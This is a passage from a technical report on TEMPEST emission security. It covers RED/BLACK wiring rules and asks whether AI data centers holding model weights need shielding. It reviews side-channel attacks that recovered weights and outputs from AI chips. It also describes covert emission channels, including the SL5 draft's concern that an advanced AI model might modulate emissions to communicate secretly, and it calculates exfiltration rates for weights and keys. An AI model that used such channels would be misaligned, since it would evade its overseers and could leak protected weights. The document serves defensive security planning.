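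Reliable public prices for shielded rooms are scarce. A 1986 GAO report described a $500,000 enclosure, which would now cost about $1.5 million if its price had kept pace with US consumer prices. Without a room size, that figure gives only a rough idea of scale. Cushman & Wakefield allows 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and accredit a SCIF.

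## Separating classified wiring from everything else

Power lines, telephone cables, network links and pipes have to leave a secure room. If one of them picks up a RED signal, it can carry that signal out of the building, even if the equipment emits little and the room has a good zone grade. The main public rules for preventing this are in NSTISSC's *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), usually known as NSTISSAM TEMPEST/2-95.

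### How a RED signal gets onto another line

The simplest route is a shared wire. A RED server draws a current that varies slightly with its data. If a BLACK device uses the same power circuit, that current produces a small voltage along the wire they share:

voltage = current × impedance.

The BLACK device receives this voltage along with its power and may pass it on to its own outgoing line. A shared ground wire has the same effect. Ten meters of ordinary power wire has a resistance below 0.1 ohm, but its inductance gives it an impedance of about 63 ohms at 1 MHz, so a leaked current of 1 milliampere at that frequency produces about 63 millivolts.

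Signals can also cross between wires that do not touch. A changing voltage on one wire pushes current through the capacitance between them, and a changing current induces a voltage through its magnetic field. Both effects grow with frequency and with the length of the parallel run. For two single wires at height h above a metal floor, a distance d apart, the induced voltage is approximately

voltage = 2π × frequency × M × length × current

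M = 0.1 × ln(1 + 4h² ÷ d²) microhenries per meter.

Suppose two wires run side by side for 30 m, both 5 cm above the metal, and one carries a data current of 1 milliampere at 100 kHz. If the wires are 5 cm apart, the other picks up about 3 millivolts. At 15 cm it picks up about 0.7 millivolts, a reduction of 13 dB. Twisted pairs and shields would greatly reduce both voltages, but a good receiver can work with microvolts.

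A metal pipe or air duct near the equipment picks up signals in the same way and may run to the street. Distance along the conductor protects poorly, since the CIA read plain text a quarter of a mile down a signal line in 1951.

### The distances in TEMPEST/2-95

NSA released the guidance, which replaced a 1982 document, after a freedom-of-information appeal. The CTTA decides which of the guidance's separation distances a facility has to follow, and NSTISSC told agencies not to commit money without the CTTA's agreement.

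The recommendations come in nine sets, one for each combination of three equipment levels and three facility zones. In this table, the shorter distance is for Level I equipment, which emits the least, and the longer one is for all other RED equipment. The ranges in the headings give the size of the inspectable space.

| Distance from RED equipment to | Zone A (under 20 m) | Zone B (20 to 100 m) | Zone C (over 100 m) |
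|---|---|---|---|
| BLACK equipment | 50 cm or 1 m | 50 cm or 1 m, but none for Level III or untested equipment | None |
| BLACK wire that leaves the inspectable space or connects to a transmitter | 50 cm or 1 m | 50 cm or 1 m | 50 cm or 1 m |
| BLACK power line | 50 cm or 1 m | 50 cm or 1 m | 50 cm or 1 m, only if it connects to a transmitter |
| Pipe or other fortuitous conductor that leaves the inspectable space | 50 cm or 1 m | 1 m, for Level III or untested equipment only | None |
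| Radio transmitter | 3 m, except for Level I | 3 m, except for Level I | 3 m, except for Level I |

The distances between cables are much shorter. A RED cable should be at least 5 cm from a BLACK power line and from any BLACK wire that leaves the inspectable space or connects to a transmitter. In Zone C, the rule applies to a power line only if it connects to a transmitter. If the cables run in parallel for more than 30 m, the minimum rises to 15 cm. In the example above, wires 15 cm apart would have to run together for about 130 m, roughly four times as far, to pick up as much as wires 5 cm apart do in 30 m. NSTISSC does not explain how it chose the figures. RED and BLACK wires should never share a tray or conduit.

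Level I equipment needs only half the separation distances and is exempt from the transmitter rule and some restrictions on power. Level II equipment has to keep the same distances as an untested office computer, except in Zone B, where only the untested computers have to stay 1 m from pipes and other fortuitous conductors. That is reasonable, because they are noisier. But NSTISSC also asks for 1 m between Level II equipment and BLACK equipment and sets no such distance for the untested computers, which is probably a mistake. An installer should assume that the 1 m from BLACK equipment applies to both.

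A larger inspectable space removes items from the list but does not shorten the separation distances for the rest. Pipes, for example, are not on the list for Zone C. Leaving them out is hard to reconcile with ANSSI's estimate that eavesdroppers can pick up conducted signals from several hundred meters away, so a long metal pipe deserves attention even on a large site.

Shielding a cable does not reduce the required separation. In Zone A, RED copper cables should have an overall shield and still keep the full 5 cm separation. In the other zones, they need a shield only if the manufacturer's instructions or the TEMPEST certificate require one. If an installer cannot keep the required separation, the CTTA has to consider filters or other countermeasures, and in an existing building may ask for a test first.

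NSTISSC adds that extra precautions may be needed if the inspectable space is less than 8 m or a wall is shared with strangers. Germany also requires a case-by-case decision below 8 m, which suggests that both took the figure from NATO.

### What changed in 2014

CNSSAM TEMPEST/1-13, newer guidance with the same title, is dated January 17, 2014. Its full text is not public, but several public documents cite it and describe some of its contents.

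Ignyte's *V-245755* reproduces the Defense Department's inspection check for RED equipment. The check requires 1 m between RED equipment and any BLACK line that connects to a transmitter, or any BLACK device with such a line. It requires 30 cm for other BLACK lines that leave the inspectable space directly, compared with 50 cm or 1 m in 1995. It sets no distance for BLACK equipment that has no link to a transmitter.

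The reduction to 30 cm probably comes from the 2014 guidance, but the check cites several documents without linking the figure to any one of them. STIG Viewer (2014) dates a video-conferencing checklist to February 11, less than four weeks after the new guidance, and that checklist still listed 50 cm or 1 m.

The December 2025 edition of the Defense Department's checklist keeps the 5 cm and 15 cm distances for cables but waives them if metal conduit or an enclosed metal tray separates the cables. The same distances apply between RED cables and a telephone switch or network router inside the inspectable space. These distances are minimums, and the CTTA can require more.

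NATO's counterpart is SDIP-29, the installation standard that accompanies SDIP-27 for equipment and SDIP-28 for zoning. According to public descriptions, it replaced AMSG 719G and covers grounding and cable distances. Its text is not public, so it is unclear whether a room that meets the American distances would also meet NATO's.

### Power and ground

A secure facility may divide its supply into RED and BLACK power because data-related currents can travel along power wires. RED power serves classified equipment that has no TEMPEST approval. It must not supply BLACK equipment or utilities such as air conditioning. Level I equipment can use BLACK power if its internal filters are good enough.

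For other equipment, NSTISSC recommended keeping the power lines within the inspectable space if the average load was below 100 kilovolt-amperes (kVA). If that was impossible, the CTTA had to consider filters. Filters were unnecessary if the building's transformer was inside the inspectable space and supplied an average of 100 kVA or more. NSTISSC gave no reason, but a large supply has a low impedance, so a given leaked current produces less voltage, and many machines may partly mask one another's signals.

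NSTISSC preferred filters on individual devices over one large set for the whole building. A filter on a single device carries less current, so its coils are less likely to saturate, and its designer knows what load it will serve.

U.S. and New Zealand guidance differs on whether an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which keeps equipment running during a power cut, can replace a power-line filter. *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), the U.S. Defense Department's design criteria for SCIFs and similar facilities, states that a UPS inside the secure area may make these filters unnecessary. *Cable Management Fundamentals* (2025), part of the New Zealand GCSB's manual, states that a UPS does not count as a filter.

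A UPS that continuously converts the incoming power to direct current and back should block much of a leaked signal. But many cheaper models connect the equipment almost directly to the mains until the power fails, and even a converting model may have a bypass. NSTISSC also warned that a motor and generator that share a shaft and housing may not isolate the supply. The New Zealand position is safer unless someone has measured the particular UPS in all its operating modes.

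A grounding wire that is safe for mains current can act as an antenna at radio frequencies. NSTISSC recommended connecting equipment to a broad metal ground plane with leads no longer than a twentieth of the shortest wavelength that matters, which is 15 cm at 100 MHz and 1.5 cm at 1 GHz. The green safety wire in the power supply is not a substitute for this connection, because it is meant to carry current during a fault and nobody controls what other signals travel along it.

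At each end of a cable, the shield should make contact with the connector around its full circumference. Installers often gather the shield into a single wire, or "pigtail", but a long pigtail can cancel the shield's benefit at some frequencies. Designers normally ground the shield at both ends, but this can create a loop that carries unwanted currents. In that case, they can ground only one end or replace the cable with optical fiber. The U.S. Air Force manual that implemented the guidance in 2001 also included countermeasures to keep RED and BLACK signal ground wires apart.

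### Pipes, ducts and fiber

In 1995, NSTISSC advised installers to isolate a line only if they could not keep the recommended distance from it. The 2023 design criteria are stricter and treat every metal object that passes through the wall of the secure area as a possible carrier. Unless the TEMPEST review directs otherwise, the builder has to deal with each one:

| Metal object | Default treatment |
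|---|---|
| Conduit or ordinary pipe | A nonconducting joint just inside the wall, or a ground connection within 15 cm of it |
| Sprinkler pipe | A ground connection within 15 cm of the wall |
| Refrigerant line | A ground connection within 15 cm of the wall |
| Air duct | A flexible nonconducting section 5 to 15 cm long, just inside the wall |

Sprinkler pipes have to withstand pressure and fire, which is probably why the criteria do not include a nonconducting joint as an option for them. NSTISSC had also put fire and safety codes ahead of isolation. Grounding is probably less effective at high frequencies, because even 15 cm of wire has an impedance of roughly 90 ohms at 100 MHz.

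A plastic section remains effective when the pipe is full of water, because 15 cm of typical tap water in a 25 mm bore has a resistance of about 6,000 ohms or more. A metal bracket or a later repair that bridges the plastic is a greater danger.

Optical fiber avoids most of these problems. The 1995 guidance lets RED and BLACK fibers share a tray but not a multifiber cable, because someone could easily connect the wrong fiber. A BLACK fiber cable in a RED tray must contain no metal, and each fiber needs an opaque, nonconducting sheath. If a fiber cable has a steel strengthening wire, installers have to treat it as copper.

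The GCSB requires fiber for the main cabling of systems classified Confidential or above and recommends it for everything else. It considers fiber with metal armor unsuitable for secure installations. Copper takes up more space because it needs separation. *MIL-HDBK-232A*, an older US military handbook, called for separate conduits or ducts for RED signals, RED power, BLACK signals, BLACK power, and other lines such as doorbells and fire alarms.

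### Telephones, loudspeakers and radios

An ordinary office telephone is BLACK equipment, and its line almost always leaves the building. It can leak information because the line can pick up a RED signal from nearby equipment, and because parts of the telephone can act as a microphone even when the handset is down.

A filter on a telephone line still lets through any RED signal at voice frequencies. An optical isolator converts the signal to light and back, leaving no electrical path. According to NSTISSC, the best isolators provide more than 120 dB of isolation from direct current to 10 GHz. It recommended installing filters or isolators where the main telephone lines leave the inspectable space, which takes fewer of them than protecting each telephone.

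Loudspeakers for announcements and fire alarms can also act as microphones. The usual remedy is an amplifier inside the secure area that passes sound only toward the speakers. For a fire alarm, UFC 4-010-05 requires this amplifier to meet the fire-safety standard too, so an ordinary audio amplifier may not be acceptable.

Radio transmitters need the most separation because they can rebroadcast stray RED signals. US documents use the cover name NONSTOP for a related problem, which a separate secret instruction covers. NSTISSC does not define the term, but calls NONSTOP the main TEMPEST vulnerability of aircraft, ships and transportable military systems. These all carry powerful radios close to classified equipment, so NONSTOP probably concerns transmitters picking up RED signals.

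The 1995 guidance is inconsistent about radios. One passage says that wireless systems should be prohibited "in all cases", while another allows transmitters if they are necessary, the CTTA has reviewed them and they are far enough away. The 2014 guidance seems to distinguish between kinds of transmitter. Aruba's *Government RF Regulations Made Easy*, a post on the network manufacturer's forum, gives these distances from RED equipment:

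| Transmitter | Distance |
|---|---|
| Fixed, capable of more than 100 milliwatts | 3 m |
| Fixed, up to 100 milliwatts | 1 m |
| Mobile, capable of more than 100 milliwatts | 1 m |
| Carried through the room | None |
| Proximity badge | Ask the CTTA |

Aruba's list has a second entry for fixed low-power devices, with no minimum distance, which was probably meant to say mobile devices. The power limit refers to the most a device can transmit, so turning down a Wi-Fi access point does not reduce its required distance. Aruba's account is second-hand, but UFC 4-010-05 supports the 3 m figure. It cites the 2014 guidance and requires lockers for visitors' phones to be at least 3 m from equipment that handles unencrypted classified data. The longer distance makes sense because a phone in a locker stays in one place and may still be transmitting.

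### Protection against tapping

A protected distribution system (PDS) guards a cable that carries unencrypted classified data through a less secure area. It typically consists of strong conduit, locked boxes and regular inspections. It mainly protects against someone tapping the cable, while emission control deals with signals that escape without anyone touching it. The current instruction is CNSSI 7003. Its predecessor, NSTISSI 7003, covered the approval, design, installation and maintenance of these systems and referred installers to TEMPEST/2-95.

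A RED copper cable inside a SCIF must be kept apart from BLACK lines but doesn't need a PDS. A RED fiber cable through a public corridor gives off no radio signal but needs a PDS, because someone could cut into it or bend it to draw off light. Steel conduit can both contain a copper cable's emissions and protect the cable from tampering, but it may become a fortuitous conductor if it continues out of the building.

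UFC 4-010-05 advises designers to avoid a protected distribution system (PDS) where possible because of the inspections it requires. They can keep the cable inside the secure area, or put the encryptor in or next to that area so that only encrypted data travels farther.

### Correcting one equipment room

As an example with invented measurements, suppose a small equipment room has 15 m of inspectable space and contains ordinary, untested servers. Under the 1995 guidance, the servers are in Zone A, so the 1 m distances for untested equipment apply.

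The RED server rack stands 40 cm from a metal water pipe that runs to the street. To save space, someone has mounted the BLACK network switch at the top of the same rack. The encryptor is on a shelf 3 m away. An unshielded copper cable carries plain text from the servers to the encryptor, in the same tray as a telephone line that leaves the building. The telephone line also passes 20 cm behind the RED rack. All the equipment uses one power circuit, which has an average load of 8 kVA and draws from a transformer outside the inspectable space.

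| As found | What is wrong | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Water pipe 40 cm from the RED rack | It should be 1 m away | Move the rack to 1.2 m from the pipe |
| BLACK switch in the RED rack | It should be 1 m away | Put it in its own rack, 1.2 m from the RED one |
| Telephone line 20 cm behind the RED rack | It should be 1 m away | Route it along the far side of the BLACK rack |
| Plain-text cable and telephone line in one tray | They need separate trays at least 5 cm apart, and the plain-text cable needs a shield | Move the encryptor into the RED rack and use a short shielded cable |
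| One power circuit for everything | RED servers and BLACK equipment with outgoing lines should not share an unfiltered circuit | Give the RED rack its own circuit |
| Power lines leave the inspectable space with a load under 100 kVA | The CTTA has to consider filters | Fit a filter at the RED rack if he recommends one |

If both racks are 60 cm wide, the new layout takes up 3.6 m of wall. The new BLACK power circuit must also stay at least 1 m from the RED rack. GCSB recommends standardizing rack and cable layouts, partly because this helps keep RED and BLACK systems apart when staff later add equipment.

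The encryptor's RED and BLACK connectors are on the same case, so a copper cable from the BLACK side would start within centimeters of RED circuits. The manufacturer is responsible for the internal separation, which the device's TEMPEST test has to cover. The installer can avoid adding to the problem by using metal-free fiber between the encryptor and the BLACK switch. If the encryptor has only a copper port, the CTTA has to approve the arrangement.

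The pipe now meets the 1995 distance, so that guidance requires no further work. If the room were a new SCIF, the 2023 criteria would also call for a nonconducting joint or a ground connection where the pipe passes through the wall.

The next table shows how the original layout would fare under other conditions. The last column covers only the two Defense Department checks for equipment and cables.

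| Original fault | Level I servers, Zone A | Untested servers, Zone C | Defense Department checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe at 40 cm | Too close by 10 cm | Acceptable | No distance given |
| BLACK switch in the RED rack | Too close | Acceptable, but its outgoing copper cable is too close | Its outgoing copper cable is too close |
| Telephone line at 20 cm | Too close by 30 cm | Too close by 80 cm | Too close by 10 cm |
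| Shared tray | Not allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed without 5 cm or a metal barrier |
| Shared power circuit | Acceptable | Not allowed without a filter | Not covered |

The telephone line and the shared tray fail in every column, and both are cheap to fix before the equipment goes into service. Level I servers would cost much more and fix only the power fault.

UFC 4-010-05 states that facilities on military bases in the United States normally need no TEMPEST countermeasures beyond RED/BLACK separation. On such a base, correct wiring may therefore be the only emission protection a room has.

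## Whether AI data centers need emission protection

The national rules protect classified information, but an AI company's most valuable secrets are usually not classified. These include a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, which are valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model. No CTTA reviews the building that holds the weights, so the company has to judge for itself whether emissions are a serious threat.

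### What the proposals require

In 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organization RAND proposed five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights*. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), could plausibly stop attacks by the most capable states. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the RAND researchers identified 38 ways to attack a model's weights and estimated how feasible each was.

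The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with AI companies, data center operators and security specialists, is writing a standard for the top level. Version 0.1 of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) came out in March, and the latest public version appears to be the June 4 update (SL5 Task Force, 2026). The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

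Under the draft, any system with network access to the protected information must be in a "Red Zone", a hardened area modeled on a SCIF. Each Red Zone needs radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning to stop anyone from learning about the work through the power line, and wired connections only. The systems that handle the most sensitive weights also need shielded racks.

This is stricter than the rule for SCIFs, where the CTTA orders shielding only if a review finds a need. According to Strategic Solutions Unlimited's *What is TEMPEST?*, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memo in 2022 requiring radio shielding in all future SCIFs, but then withdrew it.

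Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a TEMPEST zone for Red Zones or decided whether racks need the full attenuation in NSA 94-106. The draft applies NSA's figure for power filters, 100 dB from 1 kHz upward, to the racks. The 1.9 mm steel sheet in the earlier example would weaken a 1 kHz magnetic field from a nearby coil by only about 36 dB, so a rack would need steel more than 5 mm thick to reach 100 dB.

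They also ask whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Under the draft, the chief security officer or site security manager who approves the facility works for the company that pays for the shielding. Manufacturers that certify their own TEMPEST equipment in the EU face outside inspections, but an AI company would face none unless a government agreed to provide them.

The US standards agency, NIST, has not yet dealt with buildings. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, its draft SP 800-239 (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), covers access, management, computing and data storage, but leaves the site perimeter, the building, and the power and cooling systems to separate work. The comment period on the draft ended on September 25, 2026. Several groups are working on AI data center security at once. The agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard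 for the less demanding SL3, and a government framework for AI data center security standards.

### A laboratory test in place of a building rule

Thiergart and colleagues require Red Zones to have countermeasures "per NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92". According to the title page released by NSA, that document sets out laboratory test requirements. Such a test shows whether a machine meets a limit, but not how far a building's boundary should extend, which rooms need shielding, or whether a water pipe carries a signal to the street.

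A company could try to apply the test to every rack, but it would not know whether a rack had passed, because the limits are secret. It would also have to repeat some of the work whenever it replaced a server or cable.

CNSSI 7000, which STIG Viewer lists as "TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities", is the document for the building decision. The 1995 RED/BLACK guidance, or its 2014 replacement, covers wiring. The SL5 draft cites none of the three. One likely reason is that CNSSI 7000 is secret. Another is that the draft also cites the defense contract clause for buying TEMPEST equipment, and a laboratory test is the right standard for that. The two NSA documents it cites on emissions, from 1992 and 1994, predate AI data centers.

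The missing step is to map the site and measure the distance from the building to the boundary in each direction. A government review starts with this step, and ODNI's *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* asks for the distances in meters. The checklist includes company sites if the company has sole control and a 24-hour guard force. An AI company could do this step without access to secret documents. The French zoning procedure and the 1995 wiring guidance are also public, so a later draft could use them to set measurable requirements.

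### What researchers have recovered from AI chips

Most attempts to recover weights use the same method. A chip multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total:

new total = old total + weight × input.

When the new total replaces the old one in the chip's memory, some bits change. If the total goes from 0110 to 1011, for example, three bits change. Each change takes a little energy and produces a faint signal. The eavesdropper guesses a weight, calculates how many bits would change for each of many known inputs, and compares those predictions with the recorded signals. The correct guess should match best. A TEMPEST tester also searches this way for a known signal, but the eavesdropper uses known inputs to find an unknown weight.

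In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a graphics processor (GPU) by physical measurement. They removed the heatsinks from two Nvidia Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones, and placed a probe between components beside the chip. On the older board, collecting the signals took ten days, and calculating each weight then took about six minutes. They recovered 9,564 values from a model that has millions of them.

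In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the specialized circuits that GPUs now use for most AI work. With a probe at the chip, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a very small network. They then placed an antenna behind glass, 1 m from a powerful gaming card, the RTX 4090, running a language model with about a billion weights.

The researchers describe the attack behind the second result as not yet practical. They assumed that they already knew seven weights and tried to find the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. They did this once in each of three parts of the model, using 2 million recordings. The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. The signal showed much more clearly how many tokens (words or word fragments) the model had generated, which could help an eavesdropper follow the model's activity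 without recovering any weights.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover a model's output instead. They ran a small language model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a hobbyist computer, with a probe against the underside of the board. In 97.2% of cases, their software correctly identified which of 50 medical and private words the model had generated. For words not seen in training, the correct token was among the software's first 100 guesses, out of about 128,000 possible tokens, in 67% of cases. The researchers had fixed the processor's speed, used short set prompts, and aligned the recordings with a signal wired from the board. The wire made the data cleaner, but they do not assume that a real attacker would have it.

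| Experiment | Chip | Sensor | What came through |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | 9,564 values from two layers |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Beside the chip, heatsink removed | 316 weights from one layer |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | At the chip | All 288 weights in one layer |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 1 m away, through glass | One weight identified, two narrowed down |
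| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Against the board | Generated words from a list of 50 |

A model's structure is easier to recover than its weights. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) described recovering details of a network's layers from a GPU's magnetic signal. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) recovered the type, size and other settings of every layer from the electromagnetic signals of a Google Edge TPU, a small AI chip, with a reported accuracy of 99.91%. Someone who had these settings would still need to train the network.

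None of these experiments measured the emissions of a data center chip. Horvath and colleagues expected large GPUs to be more expensive to attack, because an eavesdropper might need several probes to cover all the processing units. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues studied the Edge TPU because physical access to small devices allows attacks that are "not feasible in cloud or data center environments". That is true of attacks that need a probe on the chip, unless an insider puts it there. The RTX 4090 result suggests that some leakage extends farther, but an eavesdropper 1 m away would still have to be inside the server room.

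### What an eavesdropper would want

The number of weights in a large model is a strong argument against shielding a whole data center to protect them. At the *BarraCUDA* rate of six minutes per weight, one computer would need about 800,000 years to recover a model with 70 billion weights, and 100,000 computers would need about eight years. For some number formats, the deeper layers are harder to recover because the attacker has to guess four weights at once. The attacker also needs to know the inputs, which an outsider listening to a data center normally would not.

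A company that adapts a public model may change only a small set of weights. An attacker can download the rest and so has much less to extract, as Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken*. This matters less to the companies SL5 is intended for, since they train their own models.

Encryption keys are a much better target. The same 70 billion weights, stored at 8 bits each, contain 560 billion bits, while a typical strong key has 256. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of the RAND report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, includes attacks in which leaked signals reveal the key that gives access to the weights. The encryption-module demonstration in Kuhn's 2006 survey supports this. However, a stolen key is useless unless the thief also obtains the encrypted weights, perhaps by tapping a link between buildings or stealing a backup.

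Screens are another small target. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, some of the research ideas behind advanced models are simple enough to leak through a brief conversation or "an observed screen". The published evidence for reading screens through their emissions, such as Kuhn's laptop experiment, is much stronger.

Many of those screens are outside the data center. A researcher may work in a rented city office, with strangers on the floor above and a public street outside, while the servers are at a guarded site far away. Thiergart and colleagues include remote offices in the SL5 network and give San Francisco as an example. The office is probably a higher priority than the server hall for protection against screen eavesdropping.

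### How much distance and easier attacks reduce the risk

Large sites make all of these attacks harder. If the noise stays the same, the number of recordings needed to find a weight grows with the square of the distance. The 2 million recordings needed at 1 m would become 180 billion at 300 m, which would take 57 years to collect at 100 a second. An extra 16 dB of antenna gain would reduce that to about 17 months, but a wall that weakened the signal by 20 dB would then raise it to more than a century. The same recordings can be used to find many weights, so the collection time does not grow in proportion to the size of the model. But the calculation assumes that only one GPU is running and that the eavesdropper knows its inputs.

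Distance gives much less protection where someone can get inside the fence, or where a cable or pipe carries the signal out. A data center that rents space to several companies may have a competitor's staff in the next room.

Opponents of shielding can also argue that a spy has easier methods, as the 2026 congressional memo did for government computers. Some of these methods use the same physical effects without an antenna. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack on Nvidia's A100, a data center GPU, in which ordinary software reads the chip's power measurements to learn about private content retained by a model. It also cites work that identified a model's family and settings from the same kind of measurements, and work that recovered encryption keys from a processor's power readings. A company can block such attacks by restricting access to the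 readings, which costs far less than a shielded room.

How strong this argument is depends on what protections the company already has. For a data center connected to the internet, with hundreds of staff who can copy the weights, emission protection would be a poor first purchase. But a site that met the rest of the SL5 draft would have no outside network connections, would run only approved software alongside the weights, and would limit how fast data could leave. Collecting emissions would be more attractive to an attacker there. Because this leaves no trace, the lack of known cases against AI companies is weak evidence that none have happened.

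### Whether thousands of machines hide one another

The masking argument is that nobody could pick out one server's signal among thousands. The old ten-teletype rule relied on the same idea, but modern servers are more alike than 1950s machines were, so the argument should be tested separately for data centers.

Suppose that N machines do unrelated work and that their signals are equally strong at the eavesdropper's antenna. The signals of the others act as noise, and their combined power grows in proportion to their number. The loss to an eavesdropper who wants one machine is about

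masking in dB = 10 × log₁₀ N.

For 10,000 machines, this is 40 dB, as much as if the eavesdropper were 100 times farther away. Averaging 10,000 repetitions of the wanted signal would cancel that benefit. An eavesdropper who knew the inputs could collect that many, because a busy model uses the same weights repeatedly.

The assumption that machines do unrelated work often fails in AI training. Many groups of GPUs hold copies of the same weights, process different examples at the same time, and wait for one another before the next step. The shared parts of their signals can then add up instead of acting as noise.

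The combined strength of signals from many servers depends on their timing. If 10,000 identical radio signals arrived exactly in step, the field would be 10,000 times stronger than that of one signal, a gain of 80 dB. That is very unlikely at the frequency Horvath and colleagues monitored on the RTX 4090, where one cycle lasts 0.4 nanoseconds and the wavelength is 12 cm. The servers stand meters apart and their clocks are not matched that closely. Their signals would arrive out of step, so their powers would add rather than their fields, for a gain of 40 dB.

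| What the eavesdropper wants | Effect of 10,000 equally strong machines |
|---|---|
| Data from one machine doing unrelated work | 40 dB harder |
| The shared timing of synchronized work, by radio | Up to 40 dB easier |
| The shared timing of synchronized work, on a common power line | Up to 80 dB easier |

The last row assumes that the slow changes in current coincide and add directly on the shared supply. An eavesdropper may therefore learn more about the schedule of a training run from synchronized machines than from a single machine, which is a reason for the SL5 draft's power conditioning. The eavesdropper would not necessarily learn the weights, because each copy of the model processes different inputs and the eavesdropper would have to know them all.

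Experiments on single chips give some support to this distinction. *Kraken* made its attack more efficient by predicting the combined signal of all parallel calculations that used the same weight, instead of treating parallel calculations as noise. In *BarraCUDA*, increasing the number of inputs processed together from one to 16 meant running 14 times as many parallel tasks, but the attack needed only about 1.7 times as many recordings. This was partly because the small chip could not run all the tasks at once, so it spread them over time. Separate servers do run at once, so the *BarraCUDA* result is only weak evidence about a full data center.

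Masking also depends on the antenna's position. An antenna 10 m from one rack and 100 m from the others receives a signal from the near rack that is 20 dB stronger than the signal from any other rack. Masking works best far from the building, where the signals arrive at similar strengths, but at that range the distance already provides most of the protection.

A data center may have thousands of GPUs but only a few encryption modules and administrators' screens. Masking also does little to protect these few devices, because they emit different signals from the GPUs, often at other frequencies. The GPUs may happen to produce noise at those frequencies, but a company cannot count on it without measurements.

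### Why the decision comes early

Supporters of protection point out that shielding is hard to add to a finished building. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* warns that a builder may have to remove drywall, add foil, and fit new metal tubes where pipes and ducts pass through. Adamo sells shielding, but New Zealand similarly advises getting the cabling right from the start. Thiergart and colleagues put facility construction in their first draft because a company cannot add it at short notice.

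Shielding closer to the machines is easier to add. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that simple metal enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors could cost less than 1% as much as the AI hardware. The estimate covers components, not labor or lost operating time, and comes from a three-week study rather than a working installation. It nevertheless weakens the argument for shielding an entire building now in case the threat grows. A company could plan the wiring, pipes and floor space early and postpone the enclosures.

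Unlike the SL5 draft, the MIRI estimate is about inspectors who want to stop a data center's owner from secretly sending out large amounts of data. It assumes that a leak of a few kilobits a second is acceptable. At 5 kilobits a second, sending a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years. Sending a 256-bit key would take about a twentieth of a second, so defenses that protect weights well may not protect keys at all.

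### Signals that software sends on purpose

The leakage in the chip experiments was unintended, but malicious software can also make a computer's emissions vary in a pattern that carries a message. Thiergart and colleagues give this as one reason for shielded racks, and suggest that an advanced AI model might do it to communicate secretly. An attacker could also plant a transmitter in the hardware, as *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (2025) describes for chips that already contain a radio.

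A deliberate signal is much easier to receive, because the sender can choose what to transmit, repeat it and add error correction. The receiver does not have to know the model's inputs or guess its weights. The most that such a link can carry is

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂ (1 + signal power ÷ noise power).

Masking noise slows a deliberate signal but does not stop it. If masking leaves the signal 40 dB below the noise in a band 1 MHz wide, the signal can carry at most about 144 bits a second. At that rate, sending 70 billion weights would take more than 120 years, but a cryptographic key could get out in two seconds.

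Shields and filters weaken both unintended leakage and signals that malicious software deliberately transmits. A TEMPEST certificate is less useful against malicious software, because the laboratory tests the equipment in its normal operating modes, not while a program is trying to make it transmit. The direct defense is to control which software can run. The SL5 draft does this by allowing only tested and signed code on the machines that hold the weights. That control would not reduce unintended leakage, because approved software produces it too.

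## Working through a design for one large data center

This example uses an invented site with one hall, 100 m long, 50 m wide and 10 m high, that draws 100 megawatts (MW). A fence surrounds the hall at a distance of 200 m. The company that owns the site trains its own AI models there. The company could rely on distance, shield the whole hall, shield the racks, or shield only a small room for its keys, consoles and encryptors.

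### The assumptions

The number of racks is one of the least certain figures. NVIDIA puts 40,000 GPUs in a 100 MW site built from its current Vera Rubin NVL72 racks. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is 556 racks, each using 180 kW including its share of cooling and networking. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describes 5 MW units of 1,152 GPUs, so 100 MW would supply only 320 racks, with cooling sized for 227 kW each. Running 556 racks at 227 kW would take 126 MW, so NVIDIA must be assuming a lower average. This example uses 556 racks but sizes the pipes and filters for 227 kW per rack.

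| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Land inside the fence | 500 × 450 m, under the company's sole control | Invented |
| Electricity | All 100 MW enters the hall at 480 V, three-phase, and becomes heat | Simplified |
| Compute racks | 556 | NVIDIA |
| Highest heat per rack | 227 kW | Supermicro |
| Cooling water | Warms by 10 °C and flows at 2 m/s | Invented |
| Shielded rack | 0.8 × 1.4 × 2.4 m, with doors at the front and back | Invented |
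| Small shielded room | 8 × 6 × 3 m, with 20 kW of equipment | Invented |

### Distance alone

In open space, a signal is 46 dB weaker at 200 m than at 1 m (20 × log₁₀ 200), which is 6 dB more than the loss at 100 m. On distance alone, the hall falls in Zone 2 on the German scale and Zone C on Gabrielson's American scale.

Kuhn's formula gives a rough estimate of what an eavesdropper at the fence could receive. A server at the Class A interference limit would produce an S/N of 55 dB there if its emissions behaved like a video signal. The displays Kuhn measured would produce −2 to 12 dB, so most would be unreadable. The company therefore needs to measure its own racks before it can judge whether 200 m is enough.

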